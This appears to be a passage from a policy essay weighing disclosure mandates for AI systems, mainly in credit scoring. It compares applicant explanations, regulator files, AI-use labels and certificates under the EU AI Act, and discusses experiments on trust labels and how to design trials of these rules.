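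Low demand would be stronger evidence against a mandate if people knew what they were turning down. If most refused borrowers who had once used an explanation to correct a mistake still didn't open the next one, lawmakers would have a good reason to reconsider requiring explanations. Until someone collects that kind of evidence, low demand is mainly a reason to try a shorter or better-timed notice.

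### Because people have a right to it

An argument from rights begins with the lender's power over the applicant. Someone who makes an important decision about another person should give that person reasons, because without them the person can't sensibly correct, contest or accept the decision. This duty doesn't depend on how many applicants use the reasons, just as people keep their right to appeal a conviction even if most never appeal.

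BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of more than 40 consumer organisations, defends Article 86 on the ground that an explanation is the minimum a consumer needs to spot a mistake and seek redress. It also cites a CJEU ruling that people should know enough to decide whether there is any point in going to court. By that standard, a letter explaining a decision is successful even if it truthfully persuades someone not to appeal.

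Bad explanations count against this argument, though low use does not. Arunkumar's tests showed that a letter can give a real reason for a refusal but omit another that will get the person refused again. If the purpose of giving reasons is to help people act, a lender that sends such letters has not met its duty, even if every applicant reads them.

One can also argue that giving people reasons is part of treating them with respect, even if they cannot act on those reasons. The job applicants who felt "treated like number" seem to have wanted this respect. This argument would justify giving an explanation even when a refusal is final, but it would not excuse a false explanation, because deceiving people is disrespectful.

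Either version covers less than current disclosure laws do. Someone who is refused a loan has a strong claim to reasons, and people arguably have a right not to be fooled into thinking that a chatbot is human. But an unlabelled AI illustration in a magazine involves no decision about the reader, and if it deceives nobody, it's hard to see whose rights it violates.

The argument also gives no reason to single out AI. A borrower refused by a loan officer deserves reasons as much as one refused by software, and she probably understands the officer less well than she thinks. American credit law treats the two refusals alike, but under Article 86 a bank that stopped using AI would no longer have to explain its decisions.

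BEUC wants lenders to send explanations without waiting for a request. Chan's bidding experiment supports this, since a borrower may not see how an explanation could help her until she has it. BEUC's other main proposal is that explanations should help consumers detect breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. This asks too much, because a borrower sees only her own case, and even skilled researchers with a hundred audits struggled to identify such faults. She can report a suspicious refusal, but an authority would have to find out whether the data were biased.

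### Because institutions need it

Information can also protect the public through regulators, auditors, journalists and other intermediaries. This works only if they exist, are competent, can get the information and are accountable to someone, and each of these conditions has failed somewhere.

EU countries had until August 2025 to appoint authorities to supervise AI systems. About a year later, only a limited number had notified the Commission of a contact point, among them Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A technical file is of little use if no authority is responsible for reading it. Banks are an easier case because they already have financial supervisors, and the law firm COBALT notes that national authorities will remain responsible for AI systems that financial institutions provide.

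Reviewers may also lack the necessary competence, as those who checked hiring software in New York City showed. Access to information about AI systems is improving, at least in law. The European Union now lets bodies that enforce equality law obtain an AI system's documents through the supervising authority, which must request them from the company if necessary. The Commission's AI Office, which mainly supervises general-purpose AI and AI on very large platforms, can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and bring in outside experts.

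Accountability is the condition lawmakers most easily forget, because an inactive regulator attracts little attention. The AI Office must publish its decisions against companies. If a national authority asks it to act, the Office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it refuses, but a borrower who has been denied a loan cannot demand such an answer.

### Whether experts deserve this role

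Experts may come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. An auditor paid by the company has an obvious reason to be lenient, and an official who hopes for a job in the industry has a subtler one. Individual rights offer some protection against this. Vienna's city council accepted an explanation that a court had already found inadequate, and the matter would have ended there if CK had not been able to sue. But it took her more than five years, so few people can be expected to hold a regulator to account this way.

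Experts also make honest mistakes, as the data scientists in Kaur's study did, but a government could measure its inspectors' mistakes by giving them files with known faults and counting how many they find. If the inspectors miss most of the faults, sending them more files won't help much until they have better training or tools.

Some people think it paternalistic to require information that the public hasn't asked for. This objection is weak when the information goes into a file for regulators, because nobody is forced to read it. The objection is stronger when officials withhold information because they fear people will misread it. Someone who avoids AI-written news on moral grounds has a reason to want a label even if experts consider the news accurate. Other people would rather not know why a lender refused them, and a letter can respect that by putting the reasons on a separate page.

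Telling the public nothing would also make the experts' work harder. Applicants who don't know that software scored them can't complain about it, and complaints help regulators decide where to look. Secrecy might also damage the regulator's reputation. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use. Those experiments didn't involve regulators, but people who learned from a newspaper that an official had known about a secret scoring system would probably resent the official as well as the lender.

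Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint that disclosure crowds out better rules applies whatever the reason for a mandate. Recent EU law gives it some support. The labelling rules mostly took effect on time in August 2026, while the EU postponed the rules on high-risk systems' data, accuracy and human oversight by 16 months. This doesn't prove the labels caused the delay. Requiring a notice is much easier than defining acceptable accuracy, so politicians who want to act quickly will tend to choose the notice.

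However, the EU regulation that delayed those rules also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if the systems are meant for this or lack reasonable safeguards. Requiring a label on such images instead would have done almost nothing for the victims. When people agree that something is seriously harmful, a rule against it is usually better than a notice about it. Disclosure to regulators is still useful, because they need information to enforce the rule.

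### What has to stand behind a certificate

A certificate is meant to give the public an expert's conclusion without the supporting records. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how people respond to one, with 128, 232 and 846 participants. Participants read about an imaginary system such as MyJob, which decides whom an employer will interview, and some saw a "trustworthy AI" label.

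The label increased trust and willingness to use the system in every experiment. In the largest, whose participants roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity, average willingness rose from 3.40 to 4.04 on a scale from 1 to 7, or from mildly reluctant to roughly neutral. In the second experiment, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one did. The label's effect did not detectably depend on the stakes, and it seemed to help a music recommender about as much as hiring software.

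Certificates also made participants less willing to use systems that didn't have one. After seeing a labelled system, participants rated their willingness to use an unlabelled one at 3.03, compared with 3.32 among those who had seen no labels. That drop is nearly half as large as the gain for the labelled system. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that the second system had no certificate, so the effect may be weaker when people have to notice the absence themselves. If the effect occurs in a real market, a small company with a good system could lose customers because it can't afford certification.

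The experiments measured only intentions, because the systems didn't exist, so they don't establish the claim in the paper's subtitle that labels "increase adoption". The experiments also show that a label can create trust with no working system behind it, which a dishonest seller could exploit.

Whether such trust is warranted depends on how many bad systems get certificates. Suppose that a share $s$ of all systems are sound, and that the certifier passes a share $a$ of the sound ones and a share $b$ of the unsound ones. The chance that a certified system is sound is

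$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}$$

If half of all systems are sound, and the certifier passes 95% of those but only 10% of the others, a certified system will be sound about 90% of the time. If the certifier instead passes 80% of the unsound ones, a certified system will be sound only 54% of the time, barely better than choosing at random. The logo is the same in both cases, so customers cannot tell a strict certifier from a lax one.

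A strict certifier needs a test that unsound systems fail, enough access to run it, and an income that doesn't depend on granting certificates. It must also retest systems after major updates and withdraw certificates from any that no longer pass, because customers usually won't notice when a system gets worse. A public list of refusals and withdrawals would help outsiders judge whether the certifier is strict.

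EU law doesn't provide for independent assessment of credit-scoring systems. Among the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Providers of credit-scoring systems will assess their own systems and then attach the CE mark, the symbol found on toys and kettles. People who think the mark means that an independent body has checked the system will trust the system too much.

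### Four designs for credit scoring

Suppose a lender uses AI to score applicants and refuses 20,000 of them a year. In 1,000 of those cases, the AI misreads a fact that only the applicant could clear up, such as a gap in employment spent on a training course. In another 1,000, it underrates self-employed applicants who would have repaid, because their incomes are irregular. A government could require any of four disclosures.

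| Design | Mistakes it could correct | What it depends on | Ground that most favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-use label for every applicant | Almost none directly | Another lender to choose, or a right to a human decision | Public demand |
| Reasons on request | Misread facts about one person | Applicants who ask, true reasons and a lender that reconsiders | Rights |
| File for the regulator | Faults that affect many people | A regulator that opens the file and can act on it | Institutional need |
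| Certificate | Faults that a test can find before use | A strict and independent certifier | Institutional need |

The public most often asks for a label, though it would do the least good. Applicants learn from it that there is a score to dispute, but if every lender uses AI, it doesn't help them choose between lenders. If one lender doesn't use AI, some applicants may switch to it even though its staff judge them less accurately.

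Reasons could help the people who took training courses, because they would see that the lender had misread the gap. No regulator will discover that mistake if the course isn't in the file. Reasons would do little for the self-employed, because a letter that cites "irregular income" would be true but wouldn't show that the model exaggerates its importance. A regulator could discover this by comparing self-employed borrowers' scores with their repayment rates, although it would also need some way to judge the people the lender had refused.

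Reasons and a file are therefore more useful together. The regulator can compare a sample of letters with the model to check whether the reasons are true, and it can use applicants' complaints to decide which groups to examine. A lender that had to provide only the letters could invent the reasons, as Citibank's staff did. If it had to provide only the file, the 1,000 people whose facts it misread would have no remedy.

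A certificate could stop some faults before they harm anyone, but it would be a mistake to introduce one before the certifier has shown that it can catch unsound systems. For credit scoring, lawmakers could reasonably start by requiring reasons and a file, and reduce the label to a sentence on the application form. They could add a certificate later, which might be most useful to the banks that buy scoring systems, since they can ask to see the test results behind it.

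### When to run a trial first

Lawmakers could test these designs before choosing one, but a trial is worth running only if its result could change their decision.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 applicants with misread facts get their refusals reversed when applicants have to ask for reasons. Sending reasons to all 20,000 refused applicants would cost an extra €2 each, or €40,000. If a reversal is worth €1,000 to the applicant, the benefit covers the cost once the letters bring 40 more reversals, for a total of 60. A regulator whose estimate ranges from 30 to 150 total reversals should run a trial. One with good evidence that there will be at least 80 should require the letters without a trial.

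If applicants have a right to reasons, they should get them regardless of this calculation, but it can still help a government choose which letter to send. The government could randomly assign applicants to receive one of two versions and count how many in each group correct a mistake or avoid a hopeless appeal. Asking applicants whether the letter was clear would be much less informative, because people often feel they understand an explanation they can't use.

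The other grounds need different trials. To test public demand, researchers could let people live with a label for a few months, tell them what it costs and then ask whether they want to keep it. To test the regulator's file, they could plant faults and count how many of them inspectors find. To test a certificate, they could include some deliberately unsound systems among those assessed. If most of those passed, the government should not issue the certificate, however much the public liked it.

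Some rules, such as a ban on lenders lying about why they refused someone, don't need to be tested in an experiment first. For rules that do, the EU's delay is helpful. Its new duties for credit scoring don't begin until December 2027, which leaves enough time to compare two versions of a refusal letter.
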